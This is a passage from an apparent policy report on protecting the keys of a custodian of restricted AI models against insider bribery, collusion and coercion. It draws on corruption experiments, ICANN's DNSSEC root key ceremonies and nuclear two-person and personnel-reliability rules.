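| New partner each round, harm, 0.3% risk | 1.65 | 14% |

Harming others made no measurable difference, but the harm was 3 talers, worth about five cents. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether believing that a leaked model could kill people would restrain a custodian's staff.

The small risk of losing everything reduced bribes by about a third, a larger effect than the arithmetic would suggest. A pair that took bribes in all 30 rounds had an 8.6% chance of being caught. A gain of 9.4% would have justified that risk for a player who cared only about average earnings, and a steady bribe of 6 talers gave at least 33%. Bribes fell even though most players underestimated how the risk builds up over many rounds. Of the 27 whose estimates Abbink and colleagues analysed, 24 guessed too low more often than too high.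 The bribery model in the previous section may therefore understate how much a small chance of ruin deters people. But the players knew the exact odds for each round, so a custodian hoping for the same effect would have to tell its staff that it checks on them.

### Changing the official

Rotation reduced the average bribe by 44% and the number of corrupt decisions by 67%. It worked largely by making officials less likely to return the favour after taking a bribe, though they accepted bribes about as readily as before. Firms, which could no longer reward a helpful official in the next round, also offered less.

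Someone buying a key can partly avoid the risk of being cheated by withholding payment until the key has opened the file. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, tested a similar situation, in which officials had committed to returning the favour. Rotation then had no effect on how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions. This suggests that rotation does some good even when the briber has no reason to fear being cheated. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, repeated the comparison in both countries. Officials in each returned fewer favours to strangers than to regular partners, and German firms also offered fewer and smaller bribes.

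However, bribery doesn't require a lasting relationship. Abbink mentions the choice of Olympic host cities, which bribery has influenced even though a city and the committee members who vote on it deal with each other only once. A custodian could also sell a key in a single transaction.

Rotation in Abbink's experiment was also more anonymous than anything a custodian could arrange. Each firm met only three different officials, but the players didn't know this and couldn't recognise one another. An intelligence officer can find out where a key holder has moved and stay in touch. When customs services rotate staff between offices, a practice the anti-corruption centre U4 has reviewed, they separate officers from local traders who cannot easily follow. A custodian would get the same benefit against a corrupt supplier or a gang in the host city, but much less against a foreign intelligence service.

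### Two officials instead of one

Many organisations try to prevent corruption with the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to approve a decision. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it with 192 participants at the University of Munich, who earned about €14 on average. A firm could offer an official up to 12 units, which the experimenter tripled. In return, the official could do the firm a favour worth 16 units, which cost the official 4 units and outsiders 24. In some sessions the outsiders were other participants, and in others the money came out of a donation to Doctors without Borders.

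Officials decided alone in half of the sessions and in pairs that had to agree in the other half. If a pair disagreed, each official saw the other's choice and they voted again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange typed messages for one minute. If that failed too, the honest option took effect, so either official could veto a corrupt deal.

Single officials completed a corrupt deal in 25% of cases. Pairs completed 47% of deals when each official received the full bribe and 42% when they had to split it. If two officials had decided independently at the single-official rate, both would have agreed in only about 6% of cases. Splitting the bribe slightly reduced the share of deals completed, but the difference was only weakly significant (p = 0.08). Firms partly made up for the split by offering more, about 4.2 units on average instead of 3.6.

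Persuasion explains much of the increase. When two officials initially disagreed, the one who wanted the money usually persuaded the one with the veto. The corrupt deal went ahead 73% of the time if each received the full bribe and 53% of the time if they split it. Of the 132 statements Schikora classified from their messages, 56% were about how to earn more from the firm, for example by rewarding it now so that it would keep paying. Only 12% mentioned the harm to outsiders, and the other official usually answered these with an argument about profit.

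Pairs were also better at bargaining. In Schikora's statistical model, a bribe of 2 units had a 15% chance of success with a single official and a 9% chance with a pair who each received the full amount. At 10 units, the chances were 72% and 92%. The larger bribe is more relevant to a custodian, because anyone who wants a restricted model is likely to offer a lot.

*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Frank, Li and colleagues, 2015) reports that groups of three, who had to agree on whether to offer or accept a bribe, were more corrupt than individuals in both China and Germany. The accompanying data set, *Converted data* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015), covers 504 students at the universities of Kassel and Nankai. German women were the exception, as they were less corrupt in groups than alone. All-female groups were the most honest in Germany, but in China mixed groups were more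 corrupt than all-male or all-female groups. Because the effect of sex differed between the two countries, a custodian has no good reason to choose its pairs by sex.

One experiment supported joint control. In Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2018), the second person was a briber rather than an official, and both bribers had to agree before they could pay the official. This requirement had no effect in one-off games but reduced bribes in repeated ones. Horten (2018) notes in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* that these bribers could not talk to each other, whereas the groups in the two unfavourable studies could.

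Horten tested this explanation with 177 people at the University of Passau. A firm could offer two officials €2 each, and the bribe worked only if both accepted. Half of the pairs could first chat for 30 seconds. Individual officials accepted about equally often with the chat (52%) and without it (50%), but the share of bribes that both accepted rose from 25% to 41%. Pairs that could chat made the same choice, whether to accept or to refuse, 79% of the time, compared with about half the time for the other pairs, as would be expected if each official chose independently.

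Talking gave the honest officials less chance to block a deal by accident, though it did not make the officials greedier. This is the same loss of independence that made thresholds much weaker in the previous section's calculations. The evidence is thin. It comes from a student's seminar paper in which the amounts in euros were imaginary, participants received snacks, and the harm to society consisted of the experimenter tearing up a blank sheet of paper. A later study, *Communication increases collaborative corruption* (2024), points in the same direction.

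*Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust* (Lambsdorff, 2015) uses the four-eyes principle as one of six examples when discussing anti-corruption practices that critics call costly, ineffective or even counterproductive. That criticism would be too harsh for joint control of keys. Much of the value of a second key holder comes from the risk that this person will go to the authorities, but the second official in Schikora's and Horten's games could only refuse a bribe, not report it. The games do show that a veto alone is weak protection once the people who hold it can talk and share in the profits.

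### Lying for a partner

Colleagues can break rules together without anyone bribing them. *The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) studied this with a dice game for two players. The first player rolled a die in private and reported the result. The second player saw the reported number, then rolled another die in private and reported a result. If the two reports matched, each player received that many euros, and otherwise neither received anything. They played 20 rounds, one of which counted for payment.

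Honest players would match in about 17% of rounds, but the 20 pairs reported a match in 82%. The 36 people who rolled both dice alone reported one in 55%. Half of the second players claimed a match in every round. Their partners' reports influenced them. All five second players whose partners always reported a six claimed a match every time, but only five of the other fifteen did. Weisel and Shalvi think that people feel a duty to cooperate as well as a duty to be honest, and that helping a partner makes the lie easier to justify.

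Lying fell when the partners no longer had the same interest in a match. When the second player received a fixed €1 per round, the share of matches dropped to about 42%, even though the first player still gained from them. Fixing the first player's pay instead had nearly the same effect. Weisel and Shalvi repeated the main comparison with 236 students in Britain and got similar results. Doubling the payments made no difference there, but adding a guaranteed £2 per round seemed to reduce lying somewhat.

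A custodian should therefore avoid giving key holders a joint bonus for a year without security incidents, because it would give them all a reason to hide an incident. American missile crews who cheated together on their tests had a similar common interest. An attacker can also create a common interest by promising each of five holders a payment only if all five deliver.

Cheating together can also strengthen a relationship. In experiments by Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022), participants earned money by reporting their own performance to a leader who could check the reports. They considered leaders who checked less often more moral, more competent and more trustworthy, and entrusted them with more money in a later game. A key holder who inspects a colleague's work carefully may damage their relationship, and the damage is probably greater between people who expect to work together for years.

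In *Collaborative Dishonesty* (2021), Leib, Köbis and colleagues combined 123 samples, covering 10,923 participants and 87,771 decisions. They found more joint dishonesty when financial incentives were high, which differs from Weisel and Shalvi's result, and when no third party suffered, which differs from that of Abbink and colleagues. They also found that concern for others increased joint dishonesty, while concern about appearing honest reduced it.

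Averages like this call for some caution. *The truth about lies*, a 2019 meta-analysis of dishonesty in general, found substantial publication bias, meaning that studies with striking results were more likely to be published. The research-methods blog Data Colada objected that even the simple coin-flipping studies in the meta-analysis differed too much to be combined meaningfully. The same objection probably applies to a review of 21 different tasks.

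### Fixed partners or strangers

These volunteers had not passed a security check and did not risk prison. No one threatened them or spent a year winning their trust, as an intelligence officer might. Both meta-analyses found more dishonesty in the laboratory than in the field, so the percentages may be too high for real staff. On the other hand, a bribe of several million dollars might tempt people who would never cheat for €5. The comparisons between conditions are more useful than the absolute rates, but neither applies to coercion. A coerced holder could still try to persuade a colleague, though, and in Schikora's experiment one minute of typed messages was often enough to do so.

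Choosing strangers as key holders may not prevent collusion, since most of the people who colluded in these experiments were already strangers. Horten's officials had a new partner in each round and needed only 30 seconds to collude. Collusion depended more on whether people could talk privately and whether they profited together. A custodian can't stop its holders from phoning each other, but it can place them in different cities and keep their identities from one another. If they need to discuss whether a request is justified, they can do so on a recorded line. None of these experiments tested recording, but the finding about honest appearances gives some reason to expect that it would help. Having holders vote separately after a private conversation would do little to prevent collusion, since Horten's officials already voted that way.

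Rotation is of limited use within a small group of key holders. A 5-of-7 key allows 21 different groups of five, but any two groups share at least three people, so all seven holders would soon know each other. Enlarging the pool would bring in new people but also give an attacker more people to approach. The technicians and witnesses who attend when the holders use the key are easier to rotate because they hold no shares. A newcomer may also notice irregularities that a regular partner has been covering up, which is one reason banks make staff take leave.

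Fixed partners have an advantage that these games could not measure. Someone who has worked with a key holder for years may notice sudden wealth, fear or heavy drinking that a stranger would miss. A reasonable compromise is to give holders regular colleagues who know them well but hold no key shares, and to keep the holders apart from one another.

The University of Cologne's *Biases about bribery in certain countries facilitate corruption* describes an online game in which about 6,500 people from 18 countries played citizens who wanted a licence and officials who might sell it at a low price in return for a bribe. The players kept their real nationalities, and prejudices about particular countries made bribery easier. An attacker choosing among seven holders might start with those whose countries have a reputation for corruption, deserved or not. These holders would receive more offers than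 their colleagues, so a custodian that counts reported approaches should not treat a high number as a sign of disloyalty.

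## The internet's root key and its volunteer key holders

The domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use, provides the closest working example of an international group holding keys. Volunteers from many countries have helped guard the signing key for the system's root since 2010. Unlike the students in the bribery experiments, they guard something real, though each controls much less than the popular phrase "keys to the internet" suggests.

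### What the key signs

The original DNS had no way to check that an answer was genuine, so an attacker could send people to a false address. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures, which are made with a private key and which anyone can check with the matching public key. The root key signs a second key, which the American company Verisign uses every day to sign the root zone, the list of top-level domains such as .org and .jp. Software that checks signatures starts from a stored copy of the root's public key and works down the chain of signatures. ICANN's *Inside the Room* warns that if an attacker broke this chain, users could end up on malicious sites without realising it.

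ICANN, a non-profit that coordinates internet names, is responsible for the root key. An affiliate operates the key with ICANN's staff and buildings, and publishes its rules under the name IANA (Internet Assigned Numbers Authority).

### A signing ceremony

The private key is stored in HSMs at two guarded facilities, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, ICANN usually holds four ceremonies a year, and each normally produces three months of signatures. A month or two before each ceremony, Verisign prepares a file of the public keys it wants signed, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). ICANN's staff write a script for the ceremony and calculate the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

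IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) sets out each participant's role. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the ceremony room together, and then the safe room, a cage that opens only from the ceremony room. Neither may be in the safe room alone. One safe controller opens the equipment safe, which holds the HSMs, and another opens the credentials safe, which holds seven safe deposit boxes. Each box belongs to one of the outside volunteers, called crypto officers, and needs both the officer's own key and a guard key that the administrator keeps. The box contains a smart card in a sealed, numbered bag. The officer checks the bag and the box for damage.

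Back in the ceremony room, the administrator connects an HSM to a computer that has no network connection and activates the HSM by inserting three officers' cards one after another. Someone from Verisign reads out the file's hash, in person or over a loudspeaker phone, and the others compare it with theirs. The HSM then signs the keys. Before anyone leaves, the participants switch off the HSM and return the equipment and cards to the safes in new sealed bags.

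The internal witness notes the time of each step and every departure from the script, as APNIC's *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021) describes. Auditors and other outsiders watch, several cameras film the room, and ICANN has streamed the ceremonies live since 2018. Most ceremonies last three to four hours. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), the record of a ceremony in El Segundo in August 2026, includes the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the device logs and a copy of the signing computer's operating system. The participants destroyed two old HSMs that day and signed alternative sets of keys so that ICANN could go ahead with a planned change of root key, postpone it or reverse it.

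### Two thresholds

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), in force since October 2025, gives each facility its own seven crypto officers, three of whom are needed to activate an HSM. If every HSM failed, ICANN could restore the root key from an encrypted backup. The key that decrypts the backup is split among seven other volunteers, and five of them would have to bring their shares. Officers and recovery shareholders must come from separate organisations with no affiliation to ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign.

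| Role | Outside volunteer? | What the person controls | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | No | Entry to the rooms (with the witness); the guard key | 1 |
| Internal witness | No | Entry to the rooms (with the administrator) | 1 |
| Equipment safe controller | No | Combination of the safe with the HSMs and backups | 1 of 2 |
| Credentials safe controller | No | Combination of the safe with the deposit boxes | 1 of 2 |
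| Crypto officer | Yes | Metal key to one deposit box | 3 of 7 |
| Recovery shareholder | Yes | Card with a share of the backup's key | 5 of 7, for recovery only |

The lower threshold applies to cards that are useless outside a guarded room, while the higher one applies to shares that people keep near home, usually in a bank. Five corrupt recovery shareholders could rebuild the key to the backup, but they would still need the backup itself, which is kept in the equipment safes.

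Every year the recovery shareholders must prove that they still have their shares, typically by sending a photograph of the share next to a secret phrase from ICANN, according to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*. The photograph shows that the card is still there, but it can't rule out that somebody skilfully opened the bag and resealed it. If more than one share is lost, ICANN starts planning to issue a new set. This is the right time to start, because a third loss would leave only four shares, too few for recovery.

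ICANN also calculates the risk of collusion. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) puts the chance of a conspiracy large enough to use the key below one in a million, assuming that 5% of the trusted people are dishonest. This holds if two people are eligible for each of the four staff positions. The chance that at least one of two is dishonest is 9.75%, so the chance of this happening for all four positions is 0.0975⁴, or about 1 in 11,000. Multiplying that by 0.38%, the chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest, gives about 1 in 3 million. If four people were eligible as administrator and four as witness, the result would be about 1 in 800,000, which is above the one-in-a-million limit.

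This calculation also assumes independence, but the four staff members share an employer and a country, so one legal order or one persuasive colleague could affect all of them.

### What a crypto officer could sell

Between ceremonies, a crypto officer holds only a metal key to the deposit box where their card is kept. Opening the box also requires the guard key, and the box is in a locked safe inside a locked cage. Officers have no secret code, because the policy, which anyone can read online, sets every card's PIN to 11223344.

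An attacker who bought three officers' keys would still need the administrator, the witness and both safe controllers. Those four could drill the boxes open without any officer's help, so the only benefit of having the three metal keys would be avoiding drill marks. The attacker would also have to open the sealed bags, use the cards and replace the bags without leaving signs the officers would notice at a later ceremony.

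An officer's testimony is therefore their most valuable asset. Kolkman, then a crypto officer, explains in *My View Of The DNSSEC Root Key Signing Ceremony* (2015) that staff could drill into the boxes and use the cards in an emergency, and that officers check the bags and boxes so that nobody can do this secretly. A bribed officer could declare a damaged bag intact, although the cameras and the other people in the room might still catch it. An officer also attends only one or two ceremonies a year, so a damaged bag might go unchecked for months.

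A single officer is also of little use to an attacker who relies on threats. Officers have no password to reveal, and if one hands over a key, the remedy is simple. Under the 2022 procedure, staff open the box, check its contents and change the lock. Because the damage is easy to repair, it is easier for an officer to admit to a threat, even after a delay. Preventing a ceremony is harder still, because an attacker would have to stop five of the seven officers at one facility, and ICANN could then move to the other facility or drill open the boxes.

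Each officer's low value to an attacker matters because the bribery model implies that officers should be cheap to bribe. They receive only travel support and a stipend, so they have no salary or pension to lose. Under the 2022 procedure, no contract binds them to fulfil their duties. They mainly risk their reputation among other engineers. That may be enough to deter someone who guards a metal key, but a custodian that gave its key holders real power over a model would need a stronger deterrent.

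### How ICANN chooses and checks the volunteers

Volunteers apply by sending a statement of interest. IANA asks them for their citizenship, home city, employer and professional history, and for two to four referees. ICANN keeps the applications on file and fills vacancies from them. According to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, it looks for integrity, sound judgement and a wide spread of countries and cultures. It also looks for some understanding of the DNS, but deep technical knowledge is not the main requirement.

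Candidates then undergo a background check that goes back at least three years. It covers past employment, references, education and, where their country's law allows, credit and financial records. ICANN repeats the check at least every five years. Reasons for rejection include false statements, very poor references and signs of financial irresponsibility.

These checks resemble those for a responsible job in a company. They are unlikely to find someone an intelligence service has recruited, and they don't cover relatives a government could threaten. The operator does recognise the danger, and the summary of its personnel policy in IANA's *Policies and Procedures* lists sabotage, espionage and, in extreme cases, terrorism among the internal threats. The exception for national law is also a concern for a custodian, because it makes the financial check stricter for some nationalities than for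 others.

ICANN can require officers to retire after five years, but it replaces at most one long-serving officer per ceremony, to preserve experience. Recovery shareholders have no fixed term. Three of the current seven have served since 2010, which would give an attacker plenty of time to try to compromise them.

### Public or secret holders

ICANN publishes the name, country, role and years of service of every holder, past and present. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* currently lists 14 crypto officers and seven recovery shareholders from 17 countries. No country has more than one officer at either facility. Two recovery shareholders are from the United States, and the other five are each from a different country.

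Publishing the names lets outsiders check these numbers and the holders' independence without relying on ICANN's word. It also makes the officers' reports more credible, since a known engineer who states that the seals were intact has a reputation to protect. In the Internet Society's *29th DNSSEC Root Signing Ceremony* (2017), for example, an officer confirms that the ceremony followed the script without exception.

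But the list also tells an attacker whom to approach. ICANN can accept this risk because the officers control so little. Publishing such a list would be far more dangerous for a custodian whose key holders could approve, from their homes, the use of a model. Criminals have already used leaked customer data to find cryptocurrency owners to kidnap, and a published list would let them identify key holders without a leak.

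Keeping the names secret would give some protection against criminals but probably much less against a foreign intelligence service, which can watch a building, read travel records or recruit someone in the personnel department. Secrecy is also hard to restore, since a holder whose name leaks has to be replaced or guarded. Secret names would also keep the public from noticing that five of seven holders lived in one state.

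A custodian could instead divide the work between public witnesses and anonymous credential holders. Publicly named witnesses from many countries would attend each use, inspect the seals and report publicly, but hold no credentials. The credential holders would stay anonymous to the public, but inspectors from rival member states would check their names, nationalities and employers. The custodian could also keep the holders from learning one another's identities, which the bribery experiments suggest is useful. ICANN can't do this because its officers meet in one room for the ceremonies.

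Whichever it chose, the custodian would have to decide where to keep the credentials. If the holders keep them at home, security depends heavily on keeping the holders' names secret. If the credentials never leave a guarded building, naming the holders is less risky, because an attacker who kidnaps one still has to get into the building.

### Drills, couriers and the 2020 ceremony

ICANN must be able to sign even if its volunteers don't turn up. IANA's *KSK Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) tells staff to postpone the ceremony if there is time before the current signatures expire. If there isn't, they film the event, record statements from those present and drill open any box they can't unlock. Where possible, officers send their metal keys ahead by courier in tamper-evident packaging. If neither facility is usable, staff can create a temporary root key in another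 HSM elsewhere.

The pandemic tested this in 2020, when most officers could not travel. In early April, ICANN changed its rules to let it produce signatures further in advance than usual if staff or volunteers were unavailable for a long time. Later that month, a small team held a ceremony in El Segundo using keys that officers had sent ahead, while officers watched by video. The team produced enough signatures for nine months instead of three.

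ICANN then stored the later signatures and released them to Verisign as they fell due. The rules for such cases require ICANN's affiliate and Verisign to agree, and senior management at both to approve. Signing in advance gave up little control, because everyone knew which keys the stored signatures covered. A custodian that approved nine months of model use in advance would give up much more, since the holders could not know what users would ask the model to do.

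The emergency route makes it almost pointless to stop officers from attending, but it also removes the officers as a barrier to misuse. If staff can drill open the safe deposit boxes, the chance of a sufficient conspiracy rises from 1 in 3 million to 1 in 11,000, the figure for the four staff positions alone, and the remaining protection is that people would find out.

### Theatre and control

Critics have doubted the ceremonies' value from the start. Hoffman (2010), then director of an industry group called the VPN Consortium, told a cryptography mailing list that they were as much "security theater" as many of the practices its members liked to mock. In the same exchange, Thierry Moreau complained that only tamper-evident packaging had protected the key material in transit from the eastern facility to the western one, and suggested appointing several trusted couriers under a threshold rule.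 Hoffman dismissed this as quibbling over a detail of the theater.

Moreau's point was sensible, and the current policy addresses much of it. When temporary shares of the backup's key are transported, ICANN must divide them among several couriers so that no single courier can rebuild the key. If anyone loses track of a package containing a new root key, ICANN must never put that key into service.

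The ceremony's two main purposes, according to CircleID, are to produce the signatures and to let everyone witness the process. The script and cameras would not physically stop four determined staff members, but they make secret access harder. Witnesses can inspect a seal and compare a hash, but they have to trust the manufacturer about what happens inside the HSM.

Another objection is that ICANN keeps the real control. The emergency procedure shows that this is largely true, and *DNS security and key ceremonies* concedes that the seven holders are "powerless" without ICANN and the wider internet community. Kolkman answers that people have to verify as well as trust, and that the officers provide the verification. ICANN's power is also limited because the operators of DNS software choose which root key to trust, and could install a different one if they lost confidence in ICANN.

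The location of the facilities is a more serious weakness. A crypto officer writing in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) notes that both are in the United States, whose government could keep foreign officers out, and asks whether ICANN should open others, perhaps near its offices in Geneva or Singapore. Others have asked ICANN for a formal review. The 17 nationalities on the list do little to solve this problem, because the officers must travel to one country to work and the HSMs are already there. The host government would be a likely attacker of a model custodian, so the location of the devices and staff would matter more than the holders' nationalities.

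### Where the comparison fails

No theft of the root key has become public since 2010. This is only weak evidence that ICANN's precautions work, because a stolen signing key is much less useful than a stolen model. In CircleID's *DNSSEC Root Signature Almost There*, a critic argues that in practice the root key offers little more than an opportunity to trigger highly visible DNS operations. This is slightly overstated, since an attacker who controlled one network could show forged records only to the people on it. But the attacker would still have to send those records to the victims, and anyone who kept a copy would have proof that somebody had misused the key.

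ICANN can then replace the key. The 2020 practice statement commits the operator to being able to publish an interim key within 48 hours. Software operators would have to install the new key, and systems without it would stop working. Forgeries made with the old key would no longer deceive anyone who had switched.

A planned replacement is slower. ICANN generated the present root key in 2024, published it in January 2025 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry, reports that the switch went to plan, that ICANN was looking into reports of some affected systems, and that it will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. ICANN had generated an earlier replacement in 2023 but retired it before using it because the manufacturer was ending support for the HSMs, according to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root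 Zone KSK Rollover*. A custodian that stored models for decades would face the same problem several times, and each time would have to move its keys to new devices or encrypt the models again.

Replacing a decryption key doesn't undo a theft, as the DVD case showed. The thief can run the model in a private building for years without sending anything to a victim. Public witnesses are also less useful for model keys than for the root key. Anyone can check what the root key has signed, but a custodian's witnesses could confirm only that the right request reached the right chip, not what the users did with the model afterwards.

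The emergency drill is therefore the part of ICANN's system that a custodian of model keys should be most reluctant to copy. ICANN can tolerate a route that bypasses its volunteers because a broken deposit box is a visible sign that the key needs changing. If the key protected a model, the thief could already have a readable copy of the model by the time an officer found the broken box.

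## The two-person rule and personnel reliability for nuclear weapons

Issuing a new key can't undo the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, so the armed forces that hold these weapons can't rely on finding a broken seal afterwards, as ICANN does. The United States never leaves anyone alone with a weapon, puts coded locks on the weapons, and keeps checking the people who handle them for as long as they do the job.

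### Two people who both understand the task

The US Air Force calls the area around a nuclear weapon or its controls a no-lone zone, which nobody may enter alone. The two people who enter must keep each other and the protected equipment in sight. Both must also know the task well enough to notice if the other does something incorrect or unauthorised.

Aviation regulators tried a weaker version of the two-person rule in 2015, after a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the aircraft. Whenever one pilot left the cockpit, a cabin crew member had to come in. The crew member could open the door or call for help, but would probably not have noticed a wrong instrument setting. German airlines had dropped the procedure by 2017. A key holder who approves a request without being able to read it is in much the same position as the crew member.

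The officers who control Minuteman missiles, which the United States keeps in underground silos, work in pairs in launch control centres. When an order arrives, both officers compare its code with one in a sealed envelope. The envelope is in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one. If the codes match, each officer puts a launch key into a slot, and the slots are too far apart for one person to turn both keys at once. A crew in another centre must also check the order and turn its keys. A launch therefore takes four people in two places. Each squadron has five centres and any two can launch, so one officer's refusal doesn't block an authorised order.

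Missile submarines add another barrier. The captain and the executive officer must both accept the order, and some of the keys are in a safe whose combination nobody on board knows. The combination arrives with the launch order, so someone who took the entire crew hostage would still not have it.

All of these steps check whether an order is genuine, not whether it is wise. Only the president can give the order. Major Harold Hering asked how a launch officer could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force later discharged him. A custodian's key holders would have the same problem if their only job were to confirm that a request came from the treaty's council.

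### Locks inside the weapon

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon, so that people who have the weapon but not the code can't set it off. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for all American nuclear weapons in Europe, where the allied army in the host country or an advancing Soviet army might have seized them. Some early versions were combination locks with five numbers, and one person knew the first three while another knew the last three. The newest type takes a twelve-digit code and disables the weapon after several wrong attempts. Engineers have also placed the lock deep inside the weapon and encrypted settings that the weapon needs to detonate properly, so breaking off the lock doesn't help a thief.

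Encryption does the same job for a stored AI model. Unlike a weapon, an encrypted file can't count wrong guesses once a thief has copied it, but the model's key is far too long to guess.

Locks can help prevent a government from using nuclear weapons on its territory, as they did in Ukraine. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, but the weapons depended on locks and a command system that Russia controlled. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons. This precedent is encouraging for a custodian that fears its host government will seize the building, as long as the keys are in other countries. The protection may weaken over the long run, because a state with weapons engineers and several years might rebuild a warhead without its lock.

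The American military resisted the locks for years because it feared that a malfunction or a missing code would disable its weapons in a crisis. According to Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a nuclear safety expert, Strategic Air Command set the Minuteman codes to eight zeros, and launch checklists included that combination until 1977. The Air Force has told Congress that it never used such a code to enable a Minuteman. If Blair is right, officers who worried more about being unable to launch than about the codes leaking left the locks in place but removed the protection they provided. Key holders who expect an emergency would be tempted to weaken their own safeguards in the same way.

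Sharing the technology has also been difficult. When American officials considered offering it to Pakistan, the Pakistanis worried that it would contain a hidden kill switch. Aarne and Petrie expect the same suspicion about AI chips.

### Checking the people

The people who handle the weapons belong to the Personnel Reliability Program, whose rules are in the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015). A commander, called the certifying official, decides who is fit for duty. According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), candidates need a Secret or Top Secret clearance, depending on the post, and the official reviews their security investigation, personnel file and health records before interviewing them. Everyone takes drug tests, and some of those who work on command and control also face random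 lie-detector tests.

The checks continue after certification. The official must observe each member often and consistently, and members must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. Members also agree to let officials and doctors see their medical, police, employment and credit records, including those about their lives off duty. If the official hasn't been able to observe a member for a while, the official can order another interview, drug test or credit check. An illness, a prescription or a stressful period can lead to temporary removal.

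Temporary removal, or suspension, carries no finding of fault. It can last up to three months, which officials can extend to a year, according to ClearanceJobs. Permanent removal, or decertification, needs the agreement of a second, more senior official, and the member gets the reasons in writing. A commander's loss of confidence in the member is sufficient grounds. Members can return if the reason for their removal no longer applies.

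A member of the nuclear personnel reliability program who has been sexually assaulted can report it confidentially to a doctor, who can have the member suspended without telling the commander why. A similar provision would be especially useful to a custodian of AI model keys, because a key holder who is being blackmailed, or whose child has been threatened, needs a way to step aside without first explaining the reason to an employer.

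In 1977 the armed forces decertified nearly 5,000 of the roughly 119,000 people then in the programme, about 4%. Commanders were clearly willing to remove people, but the figure doesn't measure how many unreliable people they missed. It also doesn't show how many of those removed would have done harm, because it combines drug use, drinking, illness and misconduct. The programme is much smaller now, but the Department of Defense still collects annual reports and looks for trends in them. At the 1977 rate, a custodian with seven holders would lose one every three or four years, so it would need trained replacements and a safe way to give them shares.

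The reliability programme certified some people who were dangerous. *NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten, 2019) describes a 1991 study of the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, which then housed 1,700 nuclear weapons. Just over a fifth of its 5,000 service members were in the programme. Within one year, certified members were responsible for two murders, a murder-suicide and a suicide. Four cases are too few to calculate a reliable rate, but they happened under a system designed to identify people in distress.

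An international staff could adopt most of these rules, but the programme also requires allegiance to the United States. According to ClearanceJobs, the programme's list of factors for judging conduct leaves out foreign influence, which the separate security clearance covers. A custodian couldn't use the allegiance requirement or the foreign-influence check in the same form, because every employee would be a foreigner to most of its members. The nearest precedent is in NATO, where the United States requires allied governments whose personnel have access to American nuclear weapons to run an equivalent programme. This works between allies, but a custodian's members would be asking a rival government to vouch for people it might want to recruit.

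### Cheating in vetted groups

In January 2014, Air Force investigators looking into drug possession discovered that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to a monthly test, partly by text message. By the end of the month the Air Force had implicated 92 of the base's roughly 190 launch officers in cheating or in knowing about it and not reporting it. Nine commanders later lost their posts and the head of the missile wing resigned. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders used the scores to decide promotions, so many officers felt they needed 100%.

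These officers were vetted and had a duty to report one another, but each gained from the others' silence, much like the pairs in the dice experiments, and the duty did little to change that. Sharing test answers is far less serious than turning launch keys together without an order, and no outsider was paying the officers.

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes a similar case at the Y-12 site in Tennessee, which stores weapons-grade uranium. The security contractor rigged mock attacks whose results affected its pay. Managers told the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target. Several participants said that guards had also disabled the sensors on their laser-tag equipment so that nobody could "kill" them. The contractor earned top ratings and $2.2 million in bonuses before the Department of Energy's inspector general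 exposed the practice in 2004. A custodian should have outsiders test its staff without warning.

### Insiders at nuclear sites

Insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known, according to Bunn and Sagan. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a trusted longtime employee of the Luch plant near Moscow, stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In 1998 a group of employees at one of Russia's largest weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms, possibly enough for a bomb.

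Other insiders wanted to cause damage. In 1982 Rodney Wilkinson, working with the African National Congress, set off explosives on a reactor at South Africa's Koeberg plant before it began operating. In 2012 somebody at the San Onofre plant in California apparently put coolant into the oil system of an emergency generator, which would have failed if the plant had needed it.

Colleagues often see warning signs and don't report them. Sharif Mobley, who worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and told fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. None of them appears to have reported this. Yemen arrested Mobley in 2010 for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. In a study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, supervisors or colleagues had worried about 97% of the saboteurs beforehand. That figure overstates how easy prediction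 is, because it leaves out employees who worried somebody but never sabotaged anything. Schouten cites a survey in which people were less willing to step in when the colleague was senior to them, when they doubted that a report would stay confidential, or when the procedure was unclear.

Managers also pass problem staff on to others. American officers describe a poor performer with an undeservedly good review as "packaged for export" to another command. A government could likewise send the custodian an official it wanted to get rid of.

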